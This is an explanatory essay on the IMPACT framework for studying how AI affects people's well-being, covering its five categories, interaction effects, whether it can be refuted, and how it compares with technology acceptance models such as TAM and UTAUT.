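# The IMPACT framework for studying how AI affects human well-being

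## Who proposed the framework and what it is meant to explain

The IMPACT framework is a short theoretical proposal for studying how artificial intelligence affects people's well-being. The name stands for the Interplay of Modality, Person, Area, Country/Culture and Transparency. These five groups of variables cover how an AI system operates, who uses it, what product or field it serves, where its users live, and how well they can understand its workings. Montag, Nakov and Ali (2024), in *Considering the IMPACT framework to understand the AI-well-being-complex*, argued that there is no easy answer to how AI affects people, because the effect depends on how variables from all five groups combine. For example, an AI tutoring program may affect a user differently from an AI-driven social media feed, and the same feed may affect a teenager and a pensioner quite differently.

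Two unrelated frameworks for assessing medical AI share the acronym: *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* and *AI for IMPACTS Framework for Evaluating the Long-Term Real-World Impacts*.

### The authors and their fields

Christian Montag, a psychologist, was professor of Molecular Psychology at Ulm University in Germany when the article came out. His work combines psychology, neuroscience, behavioural economics and computer science, according to the biography in *On attitudes toward artificial intelligence* (2023), MBZUAI's announcement of a talk he gave. Much of it concerns technological use disorders, meaning gaming or social media habits that people cannot control and that harm them. He also works on digital phenotyping, which infers a person's traits or state of mind from the data that phones and other devices record. According to the University of Macau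 (2025), he moved there in April 2025 as associate director of its Institute of Collaborative Innovation.

His two co-authors are computer scientists. Preslav Nakov works at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. The university lists disinformation, propaganda and fact checking among his subjects. Raian Ali, of Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar, works closer to psychology. He has a doctorate in computer science, but his university profile, *Dr Raian Ali*, gives his main field as technology and human behaviour, including digital addiction and the effect of design on well-being.

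Studying how AI affects well-being requires both psychologists and engineers. A psychologist can find out whether people feel lonelier after a month with a chatbot, but cannot tell which feature caused the change without knowing how the system works. An engineer can change the feature, but needs a psychologist's methods to tell whether people then spend more time with the chatbot out of enjoyment or compulsion. Montag, Rahman and colleagues (2025) made the general case in *Bringing computer and social/psychological/medical sciences together*. They wrote that engineers and computer scientists differ from social and medical scientists in their tools and measurements, in how closely they scrutinise artifacts such as software and models, and in whether they study people or machines.

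Montag, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in general, and large language models specifically*, note that many social media platforms have closed the interfaces through which researchers could collect records of what users do. Psychologists can therefore ask people whether their use feels addictive, but cannot compare the answers with behaviour. Data that researchers collected from Facebook before it closed its interfaces showed a link between "like" counts and self-reported addictive-like behaviour. Montag and his co-authors also expect successive versions of OpenAI's GPT models to become more immersive, but nobody can easily test this in hindsight because the earliest versions are no longer on the market.

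### From a talk to an article and a book

Montag presented the framework at MBZUAI on 8 November 2023, about a year after the launch of ChatGPT. Its five categories already had their present names. His talk was mainly about how age, gender, personality and culture relate to people's attitudes toward AI, and how those attitudes relate to trust. MBZUAI's announcement described IMPACT as a way to understand how AI might affect both "attitude formation and user well-being".

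The five-page article followed in March 2024 in the journal *Telematics and Informatics Reports*. Here well-being was the stated aim, and the word appears in the title. In December 2024, Springer published *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Societies: Understanding Attitude Formation Towards AI*, a collection edited by Montag and Ali. The book's description, which The Living Library reprinted, presents the same five categories as an explanation of how people come to accept AI or develop a negative attitude towards it, and does not mention well-being.

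Later accounts of the framework's purpose do not agree. In their April 2025 paper on addictive behaviours, Montag and colleagues wrote that the framework originally aimed at understanding AI's influence on well-being. Less than a year later Montag, Xu and Ali (2026), in *Shaping attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, wrote that it had been developed explicitly to understand attitude formation. (They compared it there with another account of AI attitudes, the Five-Factor-Model, which is not the personality model that often goes by that name.)

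The 2024 abstract supports the first version of this history and also helps explain how the second could arise. In it, Montag and colleagues include culture because cultural settings might shape attitudes towards AI, and transparency because transparent systems are likely to elicit trust. Both reasons concern what people think of AI. Connecting them to well-being requires the further assumption that people who trust AI, or think well of it, fare better with it. That may be true in some settings and false in others, and it needs its own evidence.

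A survey showing that older people fear AI more than younger people do would help test IMPACT as a theory of attitudes, but it would provide very little evidence about IMPACT as a theory of well-being.

### What well-being means

Psychologists use the word well-being in two main senses, and an AI product can do well on one and badly on the other. In their review *On Happiness and Human Potentials*, Ryan and Deci (2001) distinguish a hedonic from a eudaimonic tradition. In the hedonic tradition, well-being is pleasure or happiness, of the mind as well as the body. Researchers usually measure hedonic well-being as subjective well-being, which consists of satisfaction with life, the presence of good moods and the absence of bad ones.

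The eudaimonic tradition goes back to Aristotle and ties well-being to meaning, growth and realising one's potential. On this view, some outcomes give people pleasure without being good for them. Ryan and Deci cite 1999 research by Nix and colleagues on people who succeeded at an activity. Those who had felt pressured into it were happy afterwards but did not feel more vital, while those who had acted autonomously reported both happiness and vitality.

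Defenders of subjective well-being object that eudaimonic criteria let experts decide what a good life is, when researchers could ask people themselves. Their opponents reply that feeling good is often a fallible sign of healthy living. Much the same dispute arises with AI. Suppose a woman says her companion chatbot makes her happy, but she has stopped seeing friends. A hedonic researcher would have no grounds for concern unless her mood or satisfaction with life later dropped, whereas a eudaimonic researcher could already cite the lost contact with friends.

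Many psychologists now combine the two senses. The best-known combination for present purposes is PERMA, which the psychologist Martin Seligman put forward in 2011 and which names five parts of a flourishing life. Butler and Kern (2016), in *The PERMA-Profiler*, explain them roughly as follows:

- Positive emotion covers good feelings, which a person can have at the same time as bad ones.
- Engagement is interest and absorption in what one is doing.
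- Relationships covers feeling connected to other people, and giving and receiving support.
- Meaning is a sense of direction, and of belonging to something larger than oneself.
- Accomplishment is the sense of working towards goals and reaching them. It does not require prizes: a mother who raises a compassionate family might count as a success.

Butler and Kern also built a questionnaire to measure these parts. They narrowed more than 700 candidate questions to 15, three for each part, which people answer on a scale from 0 to 10. Eight more questions cover overall well-being, negative emotion, loneliness and physical health. Each part is scored separately because a single average could hide, for example, that a person accomplishes a great deal but has nobody to talk to.

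In *Artificial Intelligence vs. Users' Well-Being and the Role of Personal Factors*, Liebherr, Babiker and colleagues (2025) adapted this questionnaire to AI. They left out the health questions and changed the introduction to ask people to think about AI, their use of it and its presence in society, and then say how often they felt what each item described. The adapted questionnaire measures what people think AI contributes to their lives. Liebherr and colleagues acknowledge that people may not fully understand how AI affects them, particularly when its influence is hidden or slow, so these judgements could be wrong.

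### AI well-being and digital well-being

In the 2025 paper on addictive behaviours, Montag and colleagues define AI well-being as the well-being of people who interact with AI directly or live in societies that AI is shaping. The term does not refer to the welfare of AI systems. The second half of the definition makes it very broad, because someone who has never opened a chatbot may still have an employer who sorts job applications with AI or a doctor who reads scans with it.

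Montag also uses the term in a narrower sense. He and his colleagues have developed a questionnaire, the AI-Interaction Positivity Scale, which the University of Macau (2025) describes as a measure of AI well-being, meaning positive feelings and thoughts during interaction with AI systems. Montag's essay for the university lists the feelings as happy, excited, delighted and satisfied. This is close to hedonic well-being, and it covers only direct contact with AI. In the same essay, Montag draws on Abraham Maslow's theory of needs, in which people seek to fulfil their potential as well as to meet basic needs, and argues that AI systems should help them do so. That is a eudaimonic aim, which the scale does not measure. People can score high on it while leaving to AI the thinking they ought to do themselves, a harm Montag warns about.

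Digital well-being is the older of the two research areas. In their 2025 paper on bringing the disciplines together, Montag and colleagues describe it as a field that links the design of digital media, which is mostly engineers' work, to the aim of protecting how well people and societies are doing and, if possible, making them better off. Typical subjects are push notifications, endless scrolling and tools that help people limit their time online. Montag and colleagues treat AI well-being as a new, related area.

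AI well-being and digital well-being overlap considerably. Social media companies use AI to choose what appears in a user's feed, so a study of how feeds affect mood fits in either field. But on these definitions, neither field contains the other. A messaging app with no AI can interrupt people all day, which is a problem of digital well-being only. AI well-being also covers AI in cars and refrigerators, and people who use no digital products but are affected by decisions that others make with AI.

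### Attitudes, personality and control

An AI attitude is a person's favourable or unfavourable evaluation of AI. Researchers often measure acceptance and fear of AI separately because one is not simply the absence of the other. Montag reports in his University of Macau essay that participants with positive attitudes did not necessarily have fewer negative ones, and that some were enthusiastic and anxious at once. Schepman and Rodway (2025) recommend two-dimensional scales to capture this ambivalence in *The measurement of attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the book that Montag and Ali edited.

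Montag describes attitudes toward AI as more cognitive and AI well-being, as the positivity scale measures it, as mainly emotional. He reports moderate to strong correlations between the two. The distinction is not very clear, since fear of AI counts as an attitude but is also an emotion.

The Person category also includes the Big Five personality traits and locus of control. The Big Five are broad traits called openness (interest in new ideas and experiences), conscientiousness (discipline and care), extraversion (sociability), agreeableness (trust and cooperativeness) and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions). Locus of control refers to whether people believe the course of their lives is determined largely by their own actions (internal) or by luck, circumstances or other people (external). Liebherr and colleagues expected locus of control to matter for AI because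 anxiety about the technology comes partly from the impression that it is mysterious and uncontrollable.

### Liking AI, using it and being better off

A person may like a chatbot, use it every day and be worse off for it. Montag and colleagues discuss a case report of a lonely man who created a character on ChatGPT to have someone to talk to, and who developed addictive tendencies. If a user in a similar position filled in a set of questionnaires, he might well report a very favourable attitude to AI. He would also report daily use, and the positivity scale would probably show that he enjoys it. If the conversations had replaced other company, only questions about his relationships or how he was coping with the rest of his life would reveal the harm.

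Heavy use does not by itself show harm. Montag and colleagues think addiction is too narrow a frame for most heavy use of chatbots, and prefer the term over-reliance. They stress functional impairment, which means trouble in everyday life such as neglected work or relationships. One lonely user might neglect his relationships as he talks to a chatbot, while another who talks to it just as often gains some confidence and starts seeing people again. Both could give identical answers about their attitude and hours of use.

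## The five categories and how they are meant to interact

IMPACT's five categories are places to look for why one lonely user benefits from a chatbot and another is worse off for using it. Montag and colleagues named some variables for each category in the abstract of the 2024 article. In the April 2025 paper on addictive behaviours, Montag and colleagues revisited the categories and added motives, regulation and the disclosure of persuasive design.

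### Modality

Modality is how an AI system operates. The 2024 variables are how interactive the system is, how autonomous it is, and whether it is "informational versus actualizing", which presumably separates systems that supply information from systems that also act. The 2025 paper adds concrete questions about whether the system can see through a camera, whether it can read text, and whether it holds a conversation, as GPT-4o does, or only puts out a stream of content, as a newsfeed does.

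Different systems hold people's attention in different ways, which is the reason to expect an effect on well-being. A newsfeed can lengthen a session by choosing posts based on the user's history, without the user typing anything. A chatbot replies to its users, and they can become attached to it because it does.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, varied the modality of a single product. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. People with the expressive voice spent about 6.2 minutes a day on it, against 4.4 for text. At equal amounts of use, they also finished slightly less lonely than the text users and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. (The voice versions ran on different instructions,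 which changed the content of the replies as well as the sound, so the voice itself may not be the cause.)

### Person

The Person category covers who the user is. The 2024 abstract lists age, gender, personality, technological self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to handle technology) and how competent people feel when they interact with AI. The 2025 paper adds education and, more importantly, motives for using AI.

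Motives differ from the other variables because they can change within a day. A woman who asks a chatbot to check an email in the morning may open it again at night because she is lonely. Her age and personality are the same both times, but the second kind of use seems more likely to affect how she feels about her life. Montag and colleagues argue mainly by analogy that both personality and motives may matter for AI, since personality predicts problematic internet use and motives predict gaming disorder.

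### Area

Area is the product that contains the AI, or the domain in which people use it, such as health, education or the military. It should matter because similar techniques can serve opposite ends. Software that analyzes a person's phone use can work out how to keep her scrolling, or it can detect that she has been scrolling for three hours and suggest that she do something else. Montag and colleagues expect the first use to be bad for well-being and the second to be good, although they doubt that a simple suggestion would be enough.

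General-purpose chatbots make this category harder to apply. *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?* (Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali, 2025) contrasts Replika, an app designed mainly for emotional support, with ChatGPT, which people use for anything from small talk to professional work. A researcher can assign Replika to an area by looking at the product, but for ChatGPT she has to look at what each user does with it. That use depends on the user's motives, which belong to the Person category.

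### Country/Culture

In 2025 Montag and colleagues named two cultural differences that might affect how people respond to an AI system: individualism versus collectivism, and power distance (how far people accept unequal distributions of power). They also added regulation, so Montag (2025) describes the category as "cultural and regulatory aspects" in his essay for the University of Macau.

Regulation can affect well-being by changing either the products that reach people or the people themselves. Singapore, for example, pays for citizens aged 40 or above to take courses on AI. If the courses make people feel more competent, a Country variable will have changed a Person variable.

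The 2025 paper's main example is the European Union. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, lists interfaces that "may cause addictive behavior" among the risks to minors. Its AI Act prohibits AI systems that cause harm through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The AI Act also imposes duties on high-risk systems, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). Those duties therefore cannot explain any current difference between European and American users.

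### Transparency

Transparency is how far a system's workings are made understandable to users. The 2025 paper gives two reasons for including it, trust and protection. Montag and colleagues want explanations to cover how a product's algorithm works, how the product may persuade its users, and the business model and intentions behind it.

A video app that tells a user it chose a clip because he watched three like it is transparent in the older sense. Under the 2025 version, the app might also tell him that the feed has no end because longer sessions bring in more advertising money. Montag and colleagues cite research on online gambling in which explaining persuasive design to players served as a kind of inoculation against it.

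The two reasons can conflict, since users who learn how an app manipulates them may well trust it less and be better off for it. Trust is not always good for users. Fang and colleagues found that participants who trusted the chatbot more were more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the four weeks. They measured trust only at the end, so the dependence may have come first.

### The lonely ChatGPT user in all five categories

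Lin's case report *ChatGPT Addiction* (2024) describes a lonely man who created a conversation partner in ChatGPT. Montag and colleagues discuss him mainly in terms of Person and Modality. Applying the other three categories to him is more speculative.

Under Person, the important variable is his motive. He wanted to overcome loneliness, and Montag and colleagues suspect he may also have wanted to escape from his life more generally.

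Under Modality, ChatGPT could give him personalised replies in a continuing conversation. This can produce a parasocial relationship, a one-sided attachment like a viewer's to a television presenter. Yankouskaya and colleagues point to several features of ChatGPT that encourage it. The chatbot answers every question seriously, however trivial, and can refer back to earlier conversations, so users feel that it knows them. It is also predictable and requires little in return, whereas friends can be busy or disappointing.

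However, Montag thinks a lonely person longs for someone to be physically present, which a chatbot that communicates mostly in text cannot offer. The University of Macau describes an article in which he, Michiel Spapé and Benjamin Becker argue that social touch is critical to satisfying relationships.

The Area is companionship, though people also use the product for work. Montag and colleagues list ChatGPT's productivity boost among the possible reasons for his attachment. One kind of use may well lead to another. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used it more intensively at the start were using it more for companionship a year later, even after controlling for how they had first used it.

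Country/Culture would cover whether he could easily see a therapist, whether people around him would look down on him for being lonely, and what the law required of the product. Under Transparency, reminding him that he was talking to a machine would probably have helped little, since he had made the character himself. Explaining why the replies felt so attentive might have helped more.

Even a full description of this sort doesn't explain how the harm happens. One possible explanation is displacement, in which time with the chatbot replaces time with people. Zhang and colleagues found that users who were more engaged with their chatbots at follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and that people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The links were weak, and the survey measured all three things at the same time, so having little company may instead lead people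 to use chatbots. IMPACT has no category for processes such as displacement, so researchers have to find that part of the explanation elsewhere.

### Addiction or over-reliance

Montag and colleagues use "ChatGPT addiction" only as a working term. They question how it is measured. Researchers have built a scale of problematic ChatGPT use by borrowing symptoms of internet gaming disorder, such as conflict, loss of control and using the activity to change one's mood, but this scale may miss whatever is specific to chatbots. They also note that new technologies, from books to smartphones, have repeatedly set off moral panics. Comparing ChatGPT addiction with social media addiction does not help much, because the latter is not an official diagnosis either.

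Their term, over-reliance, leads them to ask how constantly handing cognitive tasks to machines affects people's thinking. This is a sensible question about a student who no longer writes her own essays, but it fits the lonely man rather badly, because he had handed over his need for company.

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) offers a more useful division. It reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found no shared vocabulary. Of two papers published in 2025, one treated AI dependency as a form of behavioural addiction, while the other argued that dependence is generally less severe than addiction. The review sorted the research into three strands: addiction or compulsive use, cognitive over-reliance, and emotional dependence. The lonely man clearly belongs in the third, and perhaps in the first. The label matters because it determines which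 questions go on the questionnaire, and a scale for cognitive over-reliance could give him a healthy score.

Companionship does not have to lead to any of the three, either. Yankouskaya and colleagues, who are more willing to talk of addiction, say that relying on ChatGPT for company does not inherently lead to it. They say the problem arises when people come to depend on ChatGPT for social needs that other people could meet.

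### Interplay as interaction effects

For the "I" in IMPACT, Montag and colleagues write "Interaction/Interplay" in the 2024 abstract. In statistics, an interaction effect is a case in which the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. That is a stronger claim than saying that both variables matter. The simplest version, with one Modality variable and one Person variable, is

W = b0 + b1M + b2P + b3(M×P)

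Here W is a person's well-being on a scale from 0 to 10. M is 0 for someone with a plain assistant and 1 for someone with a companion chatbot. P is 0 for someone with regular company and 1 for someone who is lonely. Now take some invented numbers, which come from no study: b0 = 7, b1 = 1, b2 = −2 and b3 = −2. They give these scores:

| | Plain assistant | Companion chatbot | Effect of the companion |
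|---|---|---|---|
| Regular company | 7 | 8 | +1 |
| Lonely | 5 | 4 | −1 |

The companion chatbot helps people who already have company and harms lonely people. The number b1 is its effect only on people who have company. For lonely people, the effect is b1 + b3, or 1 − 2 = −1. If b3 were zero, the chatbot would add one point for everybody, and there would be no interplay even though loneliness would still lower well-being.

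If half the users are lonely, average well-being is 6 with either chatbot. A study that compared only the averages would find no difference between the chatbots, even though the choice affects every user's well-being.

Studies sometimes find no average effect. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to a companion chatbot with people who played word games over three weeks, and found no significant difference in loneliness or social health. The chatbot may have had little effect on anyone, or it may have helped some people and harmed others. The averages cannot show which happened, and a null result is not evidence of hidden opposite effects.

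Fang and colleagues did test interactions, and found one between Modality and Person. Among people who were already emotionally dependent on the chatbot early in the study, those with the expressive voice ended up less dependent than those with text. The neutral voice also looked worse relative to text as daily use rose, with its heavy users socialising less and showing more problematic use. But participants chose how long to talk, so something else about the heavy users might explain this. And since everyone in the study had a chatbot, we can't tell from it whether any version was better than none.

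A difference between two separate analyses does not establish an interaction. Liebherr and colleagues examined which personality traits predicted the contribution people thought AI made to their well-being. They ran a separate model for each cultural group, and extraversion was a significant predictor among Arab participants but not among British ones. Two coefficients can be nearly the same even though one falls just inside the threshold for significance and the other just outside it. Testing for an interaction between Person and Culture would mean putting both groups into one model and adding a term for extraversion multiplied by culture.

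Testing the whole framework this way would be very demanding. Even if each category were reduced to a single variable with two levels, there would be 2⁵ = 32 combinations, ten pairwise interactions, and sixteen interactions among three or more variables. If Fang and colleagues had divided their 981 participants evenly among 32 combinations, each combination would have had about 31 people.

Interactions are also harder to detect than average effects. In an evenly split study like the invented one, the estimate of the difference between the two groups' effects has twice the standard error of the estimate of the average effect. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting an interaction as large as a given average effect takes four times as many people. Montag and colleagues also have in mind far more than one variable per category, since they call for "a myriad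 number of variables" in their abstract.

In practice, then, a study can test a few interactions at a time, and someone has to choose them.

### Where the categories overlap

A button that explains why a user is seeing a social media post fits two of the categories. It belongs to Modality because it is part of how the system operates, and to Transparency because it is meant to help the user understand the system. Montag and colleagues seem to accept both classifications, since they write that transparency will be important "also as a Modality".

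In *Designing AI to foster acceptance*, Alshakhsi, Almourad and colleagues (2025) tested social proof, meaning the knowledge that others have used an AI without problems, and the freedom to choose a non-AI alternative. They placed both under Modality. Montag and Ali were among the co-authors, so the placement did not come from people unfamiliar with the framework. But a customer service chatbot operates the same way whether or not a thousand earlier customers were happy with it. If Modality means how a system operates, social proof does not belong there. It could go under Culture, as a social norm, or under Person, as something the user believes. The case against placing freedom of choice under Modality is weaker, because it is at least a feature of the service around the chatbot.

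The label hardly matters within a single study. The formula gives the same answer whether a researcher calls the explanation button M or T, provided she describes exactly what the button does. But if one team classifies social proof as Modality and another classifies it as Culture, a review that combines their studies will produce an estimate of how much Modality matters that depends partly on those classifications.

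It would help to define the categories more strictly, limiting Modality to what the system does and Transparency to what users come to understand as a result. The button would then belong to Modality, and a short quiz on why the post appeared would measure Transparency. But understanding also depends on the user's education, so Transparency would start to overlap with Person.

### Whether the framework can be refuted

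The more serious objection is that IMPACT does not predict anything definite enough to be wrong. It gives no weights for the five categories and, for the most part, no directions for their effects. In the invented example, b3 was −2 and the companion chatbot harmed lonely people. If the signs of b1 and b3 were reversed, the chatbot would help lonely people and harm the rest. IMPACT fits both results equally well. A finding of no interaction would not refute it either, because a defender could always say that the study had left out the variable that mattered, such as culture.

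IMPACT can be read as a guide to choosing variables. The 2024 abstract supports this reading, since Montag and colleagues offer only "a simple framework that might help us understand" AI's influence. Like a pilot's checklist, such a guide can be useful without making predictions. On this view, the test of IMPACT is whether it leads researchers to measure things they would otherwise have forgotten, and whether those things turn out to matter.

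I think this reply is right, but it gives up a good deal.

Findings can support a framework only if some possible finding could count against it. If a survey shows that personality is related to fear of AI, the result is consistent with IMPACT, but equally consistent with any other framework that includes personality.

Researchers can still use IMPACT to build theories that data could refute, but they would have to choose the variables and state the sign of the interaction before collecting data. For instance, they might predict that a companion chatbot reduces time with friends more than a plain assistant does, but only among people who use it to escape loneliness. If time with friends fell equally in both groups, that would refute the prediction but not IMPACT itself.

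## How the framework differs from technology acceptance models

Technology acceptance models specify a few variables, which ones affect which, and usually the direction of each effect. IMPACT leaves these choices to each researcher. Researchers have used technology acceptance models since 1989 to predict whether people will adopt a new technology, a narrower question than whether the technology is good for them.

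### The Technology Acceptance Model

Companies in the 1980s often bought computer systems that their employees then barely used. Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, developed questionnaires for two beliefs that might explain why. These were perceived usefulness, or how strongly a person believes a system would improve her job performance, and perceived ease of use, or how strongly she believes using it would take no effort. According to the reference entry *Technology Acceptance Model*, the model (TAM) extends the theory of reasoned action, a general psychological theory in which beliefs shape intentions, which in turn shape behaviour.

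Suppose a firm gives its accountants a new program for expense claims. An accountant who finds the program easy will probably also think it more useful, since she loses less time on it. If she thinks it useful she will intend to use it, and people mostly do what they intend. In its simplest form the model is three equations:

usefulness = a0 + a1 × ease

intention = b0 + b1 × usefulness + b2 × ease

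use = c0 + c1 × intention

Ease of use affects intention directly (b2) and through usefulness (a1 × b1). With invented values of a1 = 0.5, b1 = 0.6 and b2 = 0.1, one extra point of ease raises intention by 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 points, three quarters of which comes through usefulness.

Davis found that ease of use correlated at 0.45 with current use in one study and at 0.59 with future use in another, but usefulness correlated more strongly with use in both. Regressions suggested that ease of use may matter mainly because it makes a system seem more useful.

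Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989), in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, followed users over 14 weeks. By the end, usefulness explained more than half of the variance in people's intentions. Intentions correlated with use at 0.63, so they accounted for about 40% of the variance in use (0.63² ≈ 0.40). Ease of use had a small effect on intentions, and this effect faded with time. Two other results matter for the comparison with IMPACT. Beliefs about usefulness and ease of use influenced intentions only partly through attitudes, and subjective norms (a person's sense of whether people who matter to them think they should use the system) had no effect on intentions.

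Early work on the technology acceptance model relied on what people said about their own use. Someone who has just called a program useful may exaggerate how often she opens it, so *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* measured people's actual use of an email system.

### What TAM2 and UTAUT added

Other people's opinions probably matter at least sometimes in an office, where a manager can tell staff what to use. Venkatesh and Davis brought subjective norms back in 2000, in an extended model called TAM2. As Alshakhsi and colleagues summarise the model, social influence can change how useful and how easy to use a system seems. The accountant, for example, may reason that a program all her colleagues rely on must be worth learning.

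Three years later, Venkatesh and colleagues published the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, or UTAUT. It has four predictors. Performance expectancy is close to perceived usefulness, and effort expectancy is close to ease of use. Social influence covers pressure and encouragement from others. Facilitating conditions include training, equipment and technical support. The first three affect intention, while facilitating conditions affect use itself, since an accountant who intends to use the program still can't without a working login.

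UTAUT also includes interaction effects, through variables known as moderators, which include voluntariness, age, gender and experience. Alshakhsi and colleagues report that social influence has a weaker effect where people are free to choose a technology and a stronger one where they have to use it. UTAUT therefore included interactions between the person and the setting two decades before IMPACT, and it specified the direction of the interaction with voluntariness.

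### Four points of comparison

| | TAM and UTAUT | IMPACT |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Intention to use a technology, and use | Well-being in the 2024 article, attitudes in some later accounts |
| Variables | A short fixed list, mostly beliefs about the system | Five open categories |
| Causal paths | Stated, mostly with a direction | Mostly left open, though the 2024 abstract expects transparency to raise trust |
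| Can it fail a test? | Yes, if a stated path is missing or reversed | Mostly through hypotheses that researchers add |

The outcomes differ because the models were meant to solve different problems. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw hoped to help managers with "the problem of underutilized computer technology". With companion chatbots, the worry is often that people use them too much. Under TAM, a man who spends every evening with a chatbot and finds it useful and easy to use would count as a complete success.

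The IMPACT framework and TAM share fewer variables than one might expect. Perceived usefulness, the strongest predictor in TAM, is not among the variables that Montag and colleagues named in the 2024 abstract. Their Person category includes technological self-efficacy and perceived competence, which are beliefs about oneself rather than about the tool. Whether an AI tool helps with the task is surely relevant to well-being, and a researcher who worked only from the abstract's examples could overlook it.

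TAM can account for a system's features only through the beliefs they produce in users, such as how useful the system seems. An engineer who learns that staff rate a system three out of seven for usefulness still doesn't know what to change. In IMPACT, Modality and Transparency concern the system itself, including whether it acts without permission or explains its output.

If good studies kept finding that usefulness had no effect on intention, they would seriously undermine TAM. Acceptance researchers have also defended their models against contrary findings by adding variables, as a defender of IMPACT could. After subjective norms showed no effect in 1989, later models still included them and added voluntariness to explain when they matter. But those models also predicted the direction of voluntariness's effect, so new data could contradict them.

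The customer service experiment that Alshakhsi and colleagues designed around IMPACT allows a rough check of UTAUT's prediction. Participants rated descriptions of four versions of an AI agent, and the researchers combined several of the ratings into a score for personal and social benefit, from 0.6 to 8.4. When customers had to start with the AI, knowing that others had used it without trouble raised the average British score by 1.09 points, from 3.12 to 4.22. When customers could choose a human instead, the same knowledge raised it by 0.66, from 4.58 to 5.24. Among participants from the Arab Gulf states, the increases were 0.56 and 0.36.

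Other people's experience made more difference where there was no choice. UTAUT gives a reason to expect this pattern, whereas IMPACT would have been equally compatible with the opposite one. The match with UTAUT is loose, though, because the score measures a favourable view rather than an intention, and knowing that others got on well with an AI is different from feeling that your boss wants you to use it.

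### An assistant that staff must use

Consider an insurance company that requires its claims handlers to draft every decision with an AI assistant.

A researcher using UTAUT would ask the handlers whether the assistant helps them work faster, whether it is easy to use, whether their managers and colleagues want them to use it, and whether they have had enough training. Because use is compulsory, she would expect social influence to matter more than it would for an optional tool. If the handlers answer that the assistant is useful but that nobody showed them how it works, the company should probably pay for training.

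But when everyone has to use the assistant, use hardly varies, so the model has little to predict. She could study how willingly people use it, or whether they use it more than required, but she still wouldn't learn whether they are better off. One handler may be relieved to hand over dull paperwork, while another may feel that he has lost the only interesting part of his job.

A researcher using IMPACT would also study the compulsion to use AI. Montag, Nakov and Ali (2024), in *On the need to develop nuanced measures assessing attitudes towards AI*, describe AI's modes as ranging from mandatory to voluntary and from autonomous to supervised. Under Modality, the researcher would ask whether claims handlers can refuse the AI assistant's draft and whether the assistant can reject a claim by itself. Under Transparency, she would ask whether handlers can see why the assistant recommended a rejection.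 The Area matters because a bad decision costs a customer money, and the Country matters because employment law may give staff a right to object.

The Person category includes a risk that would probably look like a good result in an acceptance model. In their 2025 paper on addictive behaviours, Montag and colleagues suggest that someone who struggles with parts of a job may become attached to ChatGPT because it compensates for the weakness. That person may then lose the motivation to learn and become less able to make decisions alone. A claims handler in this position would rate the assistant highly for usefulness and ease of use, and would use it all day.

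If the company can make only one change, IMPACT offers no way to choose between clearer explanations, a right to overrule the assistant and more training. It also has no obvious place for workload, and UTAUT has no predictor for it either. If the company doubled each handler's daily quota because the assistant is fast, that could easily matter more to the staff than any feature of the software.

A researcher could combine the two approaches in one study. She might predict that requiring handlers to use the assistant lowers well-being mainly among experienced handlers who expect little benefit from it. This prediction combines performance expectancy, UTAUT's term for expected benefit, with the well-being outcome from IMPACT. It would fail if new and experienced handlers reacted alike. To test it, she would need some offices where the assistant is optional.

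### How Montag and Ali connect the traditions

Alshakhsi and colleagues, who include Montag and Ali, write that TAM2 has been "reframed for AI" and cite pages 1 to 7 of Montag and Ali (2025). Those pages are apparently the opening chapter of the book Montag and Ali edited, since the next chapter starts on page 9. The bookseller Akademika lists the opening chapter as "Starting the journey to understand attitudes towards artificial intelligence in global societies". Alshakhsi and colleagues cite the reframing to support their point that attitudes toward AI are worth studying because people's perceptions of a technology drive its acceptance and use. They do not explain what the reframing changed in TAM2.

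A recent meta-analysis of 40 studies, *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to using attitudes as the link. In its path model, perceived usefulness and performance expectancy influenced acceptance indirectly, through trust and attitudes, which predicted the intention to use AI. Attitudes played a smaller part in the 1989 study of ordinary computer systems. One possible reason is that people have worries about AI, such as losing their jobs to it, that they did not have about word processors.

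If the result holds, the two traditions complement each other fairly well. IMPACT's categories could help explain why people trust or distrust an AI system, and an acceptance model could then predict from that trust whether they use it. Well-being would have to come after use in this sequence, and neither TAM nor UTAUT includes it.

### The Five-Factor-Model and the loss of well-being

Montag and colleagues (2026) combine IMPACT with the Five-Factor-Model, another account of how attitudes toward AI form. According to the University of Macau (2026), the two frameworks arose independently. The paper aims to show where the two groups agree and differ, and to give other researchers a more comprehensive model. Agreement between independent groups is mildly encouraging, though both may have drawn on the same earlier studies.

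The paper's abstract doesn't name the Five-Factor-Model's authors or its factors. The model may come from a 2023 study led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard University, but this is a guess based on the study's subject and number of factors. Haslam, one of the study's co-authors, writes in *Overcoming our psychological barriers to embracing AI* (2023) that it found five main sources of resistance to AI: opacity, emotionlessness, rigidity, autonomy and group membership (AI is not human).

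IMPACT and the five barriers seem to overlap most clearly on opacity, the reverse of Transparency, and on autonomy, which IMPACT puts under Modality. IMPACT is broader because it also covers country and field of use. The list of barriers makes more definite claims, since each barrier is a reason for people to resist AI, whereas IMPACT's dimensions have no set direction.

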